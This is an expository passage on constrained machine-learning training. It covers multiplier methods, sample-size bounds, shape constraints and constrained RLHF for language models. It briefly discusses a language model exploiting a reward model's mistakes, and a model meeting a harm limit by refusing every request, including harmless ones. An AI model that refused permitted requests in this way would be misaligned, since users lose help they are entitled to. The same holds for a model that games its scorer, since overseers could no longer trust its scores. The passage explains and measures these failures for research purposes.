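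3. Count the violations on the other part, and raise or lower the multipliers to match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Memorising ten southern proposals no longer helps, because those proposals are not in the data used to set the multipliers. The multiplier keeps rising until the model changes in a way that carries over to the validation part. The validation part affects the model only through one weight per rule and one for the task. For idealised versions of the method, the researchers proved a limit on the gap between the violation on new data and on the validation part. This limit depends on the number of rules and the amount of validation data, but not on the complexity of the model.

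They compared a simpler version, which the proofs do not cover, with constrained training that used all the data for both jobs. The table gives the model's largest rule violation in percentage points. A negative number means the model met every rule with room to spare.

| Task | All data for both: violation in training | All data for both: violation in testing | All data for both: test error | Separate data: violation in testing | Separate data: test error |
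|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime communities | 0 | 2.2 | 17.3% | −0.8 | 19.9% |
| Matching business records | 2.6 | 7.3 | 22.2% | 7.2 | 22.1% |
| Census income | 0 | 1.1 | 15.6% | 0.5 | 16.9% |
| Reoffending | −0.5 | 3.8 | 35.3% | 0.4 | 37.8% |

The problem is clearest in the reoffending data. A network trained without constraints broke the most-violated rule by only 0.4 points on the training data, but by 4.6 points on the test data. Ordinary constrained training therefore had almost nothing to correct and barely improved the test result. With separate data, the violation fell to 0.4 points.

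On the three tasks where the method helped, test error rose by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Part of this increase probably comes from fitting the parameters to half as many examples. On the reoffending task, error on the data used for fitting fell from 21.6% to 15.4% while test error rose, which is a typical sign of overfitting.

The method did not help with business records, where the rules included a minimum recall (the share of true matches found) of 95% in each of 16 countries. The model broke one of the rules by 4 points even on the data used to set its multipliers.

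The test violations also include some noise. The community test set has 499 examples, and its rules cover eight overlapping groups, so the largest of the eight measured violations will usually be above zero even if the model meets every rule exactly. The noise affects both methods, so it matters more for the size of the violations than for the comparison between methods.

In a further test on artificial data, the benefit grew with network size and was small for a linear model. *Position* lists this work among the few methods that directly address whether constraints hold on new data.

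### How many examples does a rule need?

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extended a standard theory of learning to problems with constraints. They ask for a model that, with probability at least 1 − δ, comes within a margin s of the best achievable task loss and exceeds each limit on an average by no more than s. For a class of models with finite flexibility, it is enough to solve the constrained problem on

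N = C × (d + log(1/δ)) / s²

examples. Here C is a constant, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models in the class can label in every possible way. Without constraints, the number of examples needed has the same form, so in this sense rules do not make learning harder.

Halving the margin s requires four times as many examples, but cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 0.5% adds only 2.3 to d. The model also needs N examples from every population that a rule mentions. If 5% of proposals come from the south, a rule about the southern rate requires about 20N proposals in total.

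The formula is more useful for these comparisons than for calculating N, because networks often generalise from far fewer examples than it gives. A network's VC dimension is usually at least as large as its number of parameters, so for a network with a million parameters and a margin of 0.01, the formula gives at least ten billion examples, multiplied by C.

Checking a finished model takes far fewer examples because the flexibility term d drops out. With 1,000 fresh examples, an engineer can estimate an average violation on a scale from 0 to 1 to within about 0.04, with 95% confidence. Using separate data for the multipliers requires a number of examples between these two cases, because the number of rules replaces the model's flexibility.

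The theorem applies to a model that solves the constrained problem. For a penalised loss L + λR, classical theory only guarantees that the sum will generalise, and Chamon and Ribeiro note that this does not guarantee that the model will meet the requirement. Their experiment used census data and required the model's output to stay nearly the same when a person's recorded gender changed. That change altered the prediction in about 8% of test cases for an unconstrained network and under 1% for the constrained one. This rule extends to new inputs more easily than one about group rates, because a model that ignores gender satisfies it for everybody. An engineer could get the same result by leaving the gender column out of the model's inputs.

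The calculation is different for rules about explanations, such as a limit on the input gradient. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that meets such a rule on k examples, which need no labels. It bounds the model's average violation on new examples by the sum of two terms, one of which depends only on k. For violations between 0 and 1 and a confidence level of 95%, that term is 0.33 for 20 examples, 0.05 for 1,000 and 0.015 for 10,000.

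The other term measures how much the violations can vary across the models in the class, so it depends on the rule. If the rule concerns the gradient of a linear model, one example is enough to identify the gradient, because it is the same everywhere. If the rule requires a classifier to agree with a rough heuristic, the term equals the complexity of the model class. Learning to follow that rule then takes about as many examples as learning from labels, although unlabelled examples are usually cheaper.

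The bound also requires the rule to be defined for new examples. A program can check a formula such as "keep the gradient for region below 0.1" on any proposal. But when an expert marks the irrelevant background in 150 photographs, those marks don't define what counts as background in the next one. Pukdee and colleagues point out that if no pattern connects the marks, a model's success in following them on one set of examples implies nothing about others. If there is a pattern, the model can learn it, but may need more marked examples than it would if the rule were a formula.

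In one paper's experiment, a small network had to learn an unknown function from a few labels and the function's exact gradient at 20 points. A fixed penalty on the gradient error did not generalize well to new points. The paper's own method, which alternates between two models, did better. A teacher stays close to the current student's predictions while meeting the gradient rule, and the student then learns from the labels and the teacher's predictions. This method also used 1,000 unlabelled examples that the penalty method did not, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the penalty.

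Rules that must hold for every input are harder to analyse than rules that must hold only on average. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie et al., 2026) shows that, for these stricter rules, the usual conditions no longer guarantee how quickly the solution on a sample approaches the true one. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is of a kind where obeying the rule greatly reduces the model's accuracy. A sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The trained model may then obey the rule on 99.99% of new proposals, but its task loss will be lower than that of any model that obeys it everywhere. The paper limits the problem by capping the multiplier on each example, which in effect lets the model break the rule on a few inputs where obeying it would greatly reduce accuracy.

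### Between the checked points

A trend rule applies to every possible input, but training can check it at only a limited number of them. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* repeated its rising-curve experiment with a network built from sine waves, which can bend much more sharply than the earlier one. Training checked the slope at 200 fixed points, and the researchers then measured it at 10,000, so about fifty test points fell between each pair of training points. These are averages over ten runs:

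| Method | Error on the data | Places with a negative slope | Average violation | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.000001 | 37% | 3.0 | 43 |
| Linear penalty | 0.068 | 1.6% | 0.0019 | 0.38 |
| Neural slack variable | 0.071 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Network that can only rise | 0.081 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

During training, the penalty fell almost to zero while the curve still sloped downwards between the checked points. This failure differs from the one in the earlier experiment, where later steps on the task loss brought violations back. Training can correct a violation that returns at a checked point because it raises the penalty, but a dip between checked points never enters the loss. With the sine-wave network, the worst violation was also about 0.38, compared with 0.0003 before.

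The augmented Lagrangian method removed every violation in only one of ten runs here, compared with 73 of 100 with the earlier network. On average, it also fitted the data badly.

The neural slack variable is the second, always-positive network from the earlier experiment. Its loss term is half the average squared difference between the curve's slope and that network's output. The researchers built the second network to favour smooth outputs, so matching them discourages the slope from swinging rapidly and makes it less likely to dip below zero between two checked points. This is not guaranteed, because the matching happens only at the checked points.

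The size of the second network matters too. In the earlier experiment, the output of one wide version collapsed to almost zero, which made the curve nearly flat. The curve met the rule but no longer fitted the data.

An alternative is to check different points at every step. The researchers tried this in a test where the function had to be convex, using 10,000 new points at each step and ten million in the final check. With two inputs, the slack method had no violations in any of five runs, while the penalty had some in every run. With three inputs, the slack method succeeded in three of five runs. With four or five inputs, neither method succeeded in any run.

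The distance between the points where the rule is checked explains much of this. If 10,000 points are spread evenly on a grid, there are 100 positions along each axis with two inputs, but only about six with five inputs. In a funding model with thirty features, almost all of the input space would be unchecked. When the rule is a simple trend, a network that is monotonic by construction avoids the problem.

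### When conditions change

The sample-size results above do not cover new data from a different source. Group rates are especially likely to change on such data because they depend on the mix of cases as well as on the model. Suppose the funding model recommends 60% of large projects and 20% of small ones in both regions. If half the projects in each region are large, it recommends 40% in both, and the gap is zero. The next year, 70% of northern projects are large but only 30% of southern ones. The same model now recommends 48% in the north and 32% in the south, a 16-point gap that even a million first-year proposals would not have revealed.

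A rule about each input holds up better on new data. If predicted funding rises with population at every possible input, the rule holds however the mix of proposals changes. But if training checked the rule only on towns below 50,000 people, it may not hold for cities. Training can also check the rule on inputs outside the training data. The experiments on concrete did this by using a grid to apply the expert's curve at ages missing from the data.

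*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* includes a mild test of whether a rule holds on new inputs. A model learned 251 daily sets of option prices, each represented by a short code, and had to avoid prices that would allow riskless profits. The researchers found no violations with the slack method on the trained codes, on blends of two trained codes, or on random new codes. With the penalty, 0.03% to 0.06% of the points checked violated the rule in all three cases. The new codes resemble the trained ones, so this is weaker evidence than a test on prices from a later market crisis would be.

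The engineer can check demographic parity as soon as this year's proposals arrive by counting the model's decisions on them, and can retrain the model if the gap between groups is too wide. Equalised odds takes longer to check because the engineer must know which projects succeeded.

### What a careful test reports

The test data should not have been used to set either the parameters or the multipliers, so an engineer who uses separate data for the multipliers needs a third set for testing. For a rule about each input, *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* reports the share of places with a violation, the average violation and the worst one. All three are useful because a small average can hide a large violation. In the sine-wave test, the penalty's average violation was 0.0019, but the worst was 200 times larger.

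Boero and colleagues point out that a model can meet several rules on average even if there is no part of the input space where it meets all of them. To show where violations occur, an engineer should report results for each region or type of project, as well as for each rule.

Each result should also be reported with the size of the group it was measured on. Suppose a test finds that the model recommends 42% of 2,000 northern proposals and 38% of 100 southern ones. The measured gap of 4 points is within the official's limit of 5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favour of the south to 14 in favour of the north. The engineer would need about 2,300 southern proposals to reduce the uncertainty to 2 points either way, even if the northern rate were known exactly. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen proposals all obey the rule, the true violation rate could still be as high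 as 0.3%.

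## How are constraints built into the training of language models?

Most of the rules so far concern a number or a class that the model outputs. A language model outputs text, so developers need a way to score each answer against a rule such as "do not help people commit crimes", and they usually train another model to do this. They also add a different kind of constraint term, which limits how far training can move the model from where it started.

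### Staying close to the reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. An engineer trains a reward model on their choices, so that it gives higher scores to answers people prefer. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard objective is to maximise

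average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

With the signs reversed, this objective has the form L + λR, where the task loss L is minus the average reward, the constraint term R is the KL divergence, and the penalty weight λ is β. The reference model is usually a version of the model already trained to imitate good example answers.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single prompt,

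KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum over answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one short and one long, and the reference model gives each half the time. If training raises the share of long answers to 80%, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. At 99% it is 0.64. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions match, and infinite if the model gives an answer that the reference model never would. The order matters too, since swapping the two models in the 80% case gives 0.22.

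The best model for a given β multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If the long answer earns a reward of 1 and the short one earns 0, the model gives the long answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards.

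A real model can write too many different answers to add up the sum, so training samples an answer and uses log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as an estimate. In the 80% example, this is 0.47 for a long answer and −0.92 for a short one, which average to 0.19 over many samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces the KL term to control theory and states that its main purpose in RLHF is to stop the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes and losing its general command of language. It also notes that some researchers now leave the term out to save memory and let the model explore more.

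The KL term penalises large changes from the reference model, whether they make its answers more or less harmful. If the reference model gives useful advice on how to commit burglary, the term favours keeping that behaviour, so a rule against harmful answers needs a separate term.

### A limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was less harmful. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is the more helpful answer and a refusal is the less harmful one. A worker who must give a single overall preference has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. With separate questions, workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

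The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harm rankings train a cost model. Rankings alone can't set a limit on cost, because adding 5 to every score leaves the rankings unchanged. So the workers also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model's loss pushes scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones, so zero marks the boundary between them.

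Dai and colleagues first state the rule that no answer may have a cost above zero. They consider this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they instead require the average cost to be at most −d, where d is a number they choose. A multiplier then rises or falls with the average cost, as in the Lagrangian method described earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as often the most practical way to train a model under constraints.

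The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means people would prefer the final model's answer to the original's about 89% of the time.

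The multiplier can explain only part of the gains, since each round also added new prompts and human labels. A more direct test compared it with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed too much helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed too much safety, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both by less than the multiplier did. As in other comparisons of this kind, an untested weight between the seven might have done better.

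Stating a limit is also less useful here than it was for the funding official. A gap of five percentage points means the same to everyone, but an average cost of −0.5 is on a scale that depends on how the cost model was trained, so someone still has to find out what share of harmful answers a given d allows.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model refuses nine dangerous requests, each refusal having a cost of −1, and answers a tenth in full, which has a cost of 8. The average cost is −0.1, so the model satisfies a constraint that the average be at most zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this offsetting "safety compensation" and replaces each cost with max(cost, 0) before averaging. The average is then 0.8, and it can reach zero only if no answer has a positive cost. The trend rules used the same one-sided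 penalty.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Imagine sorting four answers from each model by cost:

| | Lowest cost | | | Highest cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| New model | −3 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

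The average has improved, but the worst answer has become worse. Chittepu and colleagues want the new model to be at least as good in every column, but their constraint averages the improvements, counting any decline as zero, and requires the result to be large enough. In this example the result is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75, even though the last column got worse. They acknowledge that a large value does not guarantee improvement in every column. An engineer can also give the most harmful answers more weight, which makes it harder to meet the requirement without improving them. In their tests, the method's answers were about as helpful as Safe RLHF's and less harmful, including on a separate set of harmful requests.

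A model can satisfy a limit on harm by refusing every request, much as it could satisfy the logical rules by making their "if" part false. In Safe RLHF, only the helpfulness reward discourages this. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) explicitly limits refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful help with harmful ones, and gives each limit its own multiplier. The dataset records whether each request was harmful, and the scoring model judges only the answer, because scorers that judge requests tend to flag harmless ones and would push the model towards refusing everything.

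Training a model to meet any of these limits does not guarantee that it will. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for lacking this guarantee and requires the model to meet the cost limit with a stated probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes returning to fixed penalties.

### Settling on the last model

Multipliers can overshoot and oscillate. This is a particular problem for language models because developers deploy the final model, while standard theory often guarantees only that the average of all the models produced during training approaches the best solution.

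Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use an example with two possible answers to show that plain updates of the model and its multiplier can circle the solution without settling. One answer earns a reward of 1, but the model may give it at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the best solution is to leave the model unchanged. With β = 0.05, the KL term is far too weak to keep the model there without the limit.

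They fix this by updating the multiplier with a prediction of the next violation. If the violation was 0.3 at the last step and is 0.2 now, the update uses 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, because the violation is already shrinking. With this change, the toy model settled. They prove that the last model converges to the best solution if training can choose the probability of every answer freely. For a network, they prove under further assumptions that it converges to somewhere near the best solution. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, the method met the safety limit and plain updates did worse. But they chose large step sizes to make plain updates unstable, so the test doesn't show that the fix is necessary in a carefully tuned run.

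It is also possible to leave the model alone and use a multiplier to choose among its answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, generate several answers to each prompt and deliver the one with the highest value of reward − λ × cost. Suppose there are three:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
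|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 3 | 4 | **3** | 0.6 | −5 |
| Safe advice | 2 | −1 | 2 | **2.6** | 4 |
| Flat refusal | 0.5 | −3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | **6.5** |

They prove that, if the probability of every answer can be chosen freely, the average cost can only fall as λ rises. A binary search on a small set of prompts can then find the λ that just meets the limit. Such a λ exists here, unlike in the cosine example, because the model can mix answers with different probabilities.

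For one Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in the comparison. Choosing among answers avoids retraining, but the model has to write several answers for each one it delivers, and the constraint is lost for anyone who runs the model without the selection step.

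### A limit on every example

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) return to setting a limit on every example, which Dai and colleagues had relaxed to a limit on the average. Suppose a model should refuse dangerous requests with a probability of at least 0.8, and its refusal probabilities on four of them are 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. The average is 0.8, so the model satisfies a limit on the average, but it violates a limit on every example because of the fourth request.

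The two kinds of limit also train the model differently. An average limit has one multiplier, which applies the same weight to all four requests. Tightening that limit mostly makes the model safer on requests it already handles well. A limit on every example gives each request its own multiplier, so a request's weight can grow if the model keeps failing on it.

They use supervised fine-tuning, without any reward model. For the safety task, training keeps the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary requests, as measured by KL divergence. It must also give a refusal a high enough probability on every unsafe request and a low enough probability on every safe one. The loss is an augmented Lagrangian, averaged over the examples:

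task loss + α × max(0, v + λ/(2α))² − λ²/(4α)

Here v is the violation on that example (negative if there is slack), λ is the example's multiplier, and α is a fixed positive number. The gradient gives the example's constraint a weight of max(0, λ + 2αv). With α = 1 and λ = 0.4, the weight is 1 for a violation of 0.3, 0.2 for slack of 0.1, and 0 for slack of 0.3. After a few model updates, each multiplier rises in proportion to its example's violation or falls in proportion to the example's slack.

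Besides safety, they tested two other tasks. In one, a model had to decide whether to call a software tool, answer directly, ask a follow-up question or report that it lacked the right tool. For every query, it had to give the correct choice a high enough probability and each wrong choice a low enough one. In the other, a model ranked search results, favouring short passages while keeping the relevant passage ahead of each irrelevant one by a set margin. The table gives the average constraint value among the worst 5% of test examples and the average task loss; lower is better for both.

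| | Ranking: worst 5% | Ranking: task loss | Tool use: worst 5% | Tool use: task loss | Safety: worst 5% | Safety: task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 105 | 33 | 16 | 8.2 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Limit on the average | 120 | 42 | 18 | 7 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Limit on every example | 2.4 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The worst cases improved on all three tasks. On the ranking task, the researchers also tried tighter average limits and larger fixed penalties, but neither helped the worst cases much. Hounie and colleagues write that the limit on every example always gave a lower task loss than the average limit. For tool use, however, they report a slightly higher loss with the limit on every example (7.5) than with the average limit (7), although the uncertainty is large enough that the two may not differ.

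The model refused every held-out unsafe request, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. The other methods' win rates fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. This is a good result for small models, but it doesn't prove that a limit on every training example will hold for every new request. A new request has no multiplier, and the paper gives no bound on how many examples are needed.

Some examples may be mislabelled, or may conflict with the task so badly that enforcing the constraint on them severely harms the model's performance elsewhere. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training loosen the constraint on individual examples, but penalize the square of the loosening. In one safety test, weakening this penalty reduced the divergence from the reference model from 0.2 to 0.087, but it also reduced the share of answers that a classifier judged harmless from 96% to 60%.

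### Same meaning, same verdict

Some rules about language need no cost model. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to estimate the probability that a document supports a claim. The rule is that rewording the claim should not change the detector's verdict.

One method for training a detector rewords the training text by translating it into French and back, then adds two constraint terms to the loss. The first is the average of the KL divergences, taken in each direction, between the detector's predictions for the original and the paraphrase. If the detector gives 80% for the original and 50% for the paraphrase, the divergences are 0.19 and 0.22, so the term is about 0.21. A detector could satisfy this term alone by predicting 50% for every text. The second term prevents this by requiring the prediction for the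 paraphrase to match the correct label.

The table gives average F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, over 11 sets of test data.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Best earlier detector | 78.47 |
| Both terms, fixed weights | 77.29 |
| Matching verdicts only | 78.43 |
| Correct labels on paraphrases only | 77.38 |
| Both terms, learned multipliers | 79.73 |

Lin and colleagues credit the adaptive multipliers for the gain. But they set every tolerance to zero, so the multipliers could only rise, and the comparison is between growing weights and one set of fixed weights. The choice of language also mattered, since the average with Spanish instead of French was 78.36, slightly below the best earlier detector. They also report the detector's accuracy but not how often a paraphrase still changes its verdict, which is what the rule was about.

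### One sentence of feedback

A user may want a rule that applies only sometimes, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) found that existing methods either failed to teach such a rule or taught it too broadly, so that emojis also disappeared from messages to friends. Its method, C3PO, turns the rule into training data and adds loss terms to preserve the model's other behaviour.

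Take the feedback that answers to specific Python coding questions should contain only code. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the feedback might matter, and writes prompts in each category to which it applies, such as a request for a basic queue class in Python.
2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, which look related but should be unaffected, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
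3. The engineer adds unrelated prompts from an existing dataset, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
4. The model answers all the prompts as it normally would.
5. For the prompts where the feedback applies, the model revises its answer to follow the feedback.

Each revised answer and its original form a pair, with the revision always preferred. Nobody has to label anything. The loss is

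L′ = L_pairs + λ₁ × L_unrelated + λ₂ × L_near

L_pairs is the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. For each pair it compares how much the probability of each answer has changed since the start of training:

−log σ(log(π(revised)/π_ref(revised)) − log(π(original)/π_ref(original)))

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the revised answer becomes twice as likely and the original answer half as likely, the difference between the ratios' logarithms is log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22.

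The other two terms are the ordinary language-model loss on the model's own earlier answers. They act as constraints by penalising the model when those answers become less likely, with λ₁ and λ₂ as fixed penalty weights. C3PO turns the user's rule, a form of domain-level feedback, into the example pairs, and the constraint terms stop training on those pairs from changing too much of the model's other behaviour.

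Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They measured how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, and how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply. The overall score is the average of the adherence score and 1 minus the unwanted change.

| Method | Adherence where it applies | Change where it does not | Overall |
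|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, plus unaffected prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| Preference pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO reduced unwanted change by 70% and adherence by 17%. The overall score weights the two equally, which a user might not want, but prompting would score higher only if adherence counted for about three-quarters of the score or more. The row for preference pairs alone is the best evidence that the constraint terms help, because it uses the same pairs without those terms. Removing them more than tripled unwanted change and reduced adherence.

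Adherence fell substantially when the researchers replaced the two terms with a stricter constraint, a full KL divergence from the original model on the unaffected prompts. They suggest that the model may need room for small changes on those prompts. Their constraints are at least selective, whereas the KL term in ordinary RLHF penalizes changes on every prompt, including those where a user wants different behavior.

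They also trained a small set of add-on weights for each of two pieces of feedback, then added the two sets together. Across ten such pairs, the combined model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as separate models followed each one. We can't tell from this what would happen with fifty rules, or with two that conflict.

Later work on verbal feedback mostly tries to keep more of its content. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders training methods by how much they compress a critique, from keeping the full text to reducing it to one number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to produce answers that fit given feedback, then asks it for answers that fit positive feedback. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) has a judge comment on an answer,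 lets the model see the comment and try again, and trains on both attempts so that the model later needs no comment.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL term to change the model rather than limit how much it changes. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, receives a full sentence, and complains. The same model, shown the complaint, would give the extra words a lower probability. Training reduces the divergence between the model's predictions without the complaint and its predictions with it. After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B's win rate on a test of general helpfulness rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on the helpfulness test but became slightly worse at hard problems. A complaint like this is observation-level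 feedback, so the method doesn't need to determine where general feedback stops applying, the problem C3PO addressed.

Developers also write principles meant to shape a whole model. In Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a language model generates training data that encourages a model to follow rules written by people. Stephan and colleagues note that such methods have mostly taught rules that always apply. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The document mainly explains the reasons for its principles, keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases, and generally puts safety first when aims conflict. This ranking resembles a constraint more than a weighted sum, but it doesn't show how the principles enter the loss. Developers could train a model on the same principle using example answers, preference labels or a scoring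 model, and none of these requires a constraint term with a stated threshold.

### When the scorer is wrong

In Safe RLHF and its successors, the constraint limits the scores of a learned model, so training reduces harm only to the extent that those scores track it. Dai and colleagues' cost model separated safe from unsafe answers with 95.6% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Its rankings of which of two answers was more harmful matched human judgments about 75% of the time. Its mistakes may matter more in training than in a test, because training favors answers with high rewards and low costs, including harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

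A scorer of this quality can't confirm a low rate of harm either. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the scorer misclassifies 14% of both the harmful and the harmless answers. It would flag about 17 harmful answers and 137 harmless ones, giving an estimated rate of 15% when the true rate is 2%. Dai and colleagues' figure of 2.45% is more convincing because it comes from human judgments.

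The measured effect of selecting among finished answers can depend heavily on the judge. Raising λ clearly reduced harm when Chittepu and colleagues scored the selected answers with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, but changing λ made little difference when GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers. The researchers found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models), and they argue that both ratings reflect a general judgment of quality. That is plausible, but the Safe RLHF models may also share blind spots with the models used for selection, since they were built from similar data. Only human labels could decide between these explanations.

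C3PO has a related weakness, because GPT-4 wrote the training prompts and half of the feedback, and also judged most of the results. For 14 pieces of feedback, such as those about length or particular words, the researchers used simple programs instead. Hounie and colleagues' safety constraint doesn't need a learned scorer during training, because it uses the model's own probability of refusing. But it enforces refusal, and they counted refusals by matching keywords. The method had a perfect refusal rate on one test, but on a different set of prompts the learned classifier judged 96% of its answers harmless.

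## When is it better to change the data or the architecture instead?

An engineer who wants predicted funding to rise with population can build this rule into the training data or the network architecture instead of the loss. The choice matters most when the rule must always hold, is partly wrong, or can't be written as a formula.

### The rule as examples

Data augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples. If an expert says that rotating an image should not change its label, the engineer can add rotated copies with the same labels. A counterfactual example is a copy with one thing changed to break a misleading pattern. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* describes a model that uses tennis players to detect tennis rackets, and suggests generating images with and without the players.

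The funding rule determines the labels for some copies. If a project was funded, the same project from a larger town should be funded too. If a project wasn't funded, the same project from a smaller town shouldn't be either. The rule doesn't determine the label for a funded project moved to a smaller town.

Suppose 6 of 10 past proposals from small towns got funding, but only 3 of 10 from large towns. The engineer adds copies of the 6 funded small-town proposals with the town size changed to large, and copies of the 7 unfunded large-town proposals with the town size changed to small. The funded share is now 6 of 17 in small towns, or 35%, and 9 of 16 in large towns, or 56%. A model trained on these data will probably learn that proposals from larger towns are more likely to get funding.

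The copies create a trend even when there was nothing to correct. If 5 of 10 proposals had been funded in each group, the same procedure would give shares of 33% and 67%. The number of copies acts somewhat like a penalty weight, and the official's sentence doesn't determine either one.

Weak supervision uses a general rule to label unlabelled examples. *Perspectives* gives the rule that everyone under 18 should have a negative label. A trend is a poor fit for this method because it compares two proposals without labelling either. The official would have to commit to a stronger rule, such as funding every project from a town of more than 100,000 people.

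### When copies act like a penalty

Suppose the official asks the model to ignore region, and the engineer adds a copy of every proposal with the region switched and the label unchanged. For one proposal with label y, let a and b be the predictions for its southern and northern versions, and m their average. The squared-error loss, averaged over the two versions, is

¼(a − y)² + ¼(b − y)² = ½(m − y)² + ⅛(a − b)²

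This equation is exact for any model, and it connects all three routes. The left side is the loss with the added copies. On the right, ½(m − y)² is the loss of a model that always averages its predictions for the two regions, and so can't depend on the region column. The other term penalizes the difference between the two predictions.

In an earlier example, a model predicted 30% for a southern project and 70% for an otherwise identical northern one, with a gradient of zero at both. With the copies, the penalty is 0.4²/8, or 0.02, so they reveal a dependence that the gradient penalty missed. They don't guarantee equal predictions on new proposals. Averaging the predictions for the northern and southern versions of each proposal does, but it requires running the model twice. When the dependence is on a single column, deleting the column is simpler. Averaging is more useful for the orientation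 of a photograph, which can't be deleted but can be averaged over rotations.

For a trend, the copies act like a penalty only under certain conditions. Suppose the engineer shifts each proposal's population by a random amount δ, which averages zero and has variance s², and shifts its numerical label by βδ. If the prediction is a straight line in population with slope w, and exceeds the original label by e, it exceeds the copy's label by e + (w − β)δ. Averaging half the square of this over many copies gives

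½e² + ½s²(w − β)²

The cross term disappears because δ averages to zero, leaving the task loss plus a penalty on the squared distance between w and β. If the prediction is nonlinear, a further term appears that depends on e and the curvature, so the match is close only when the shifts are small and the predictions are accurate.

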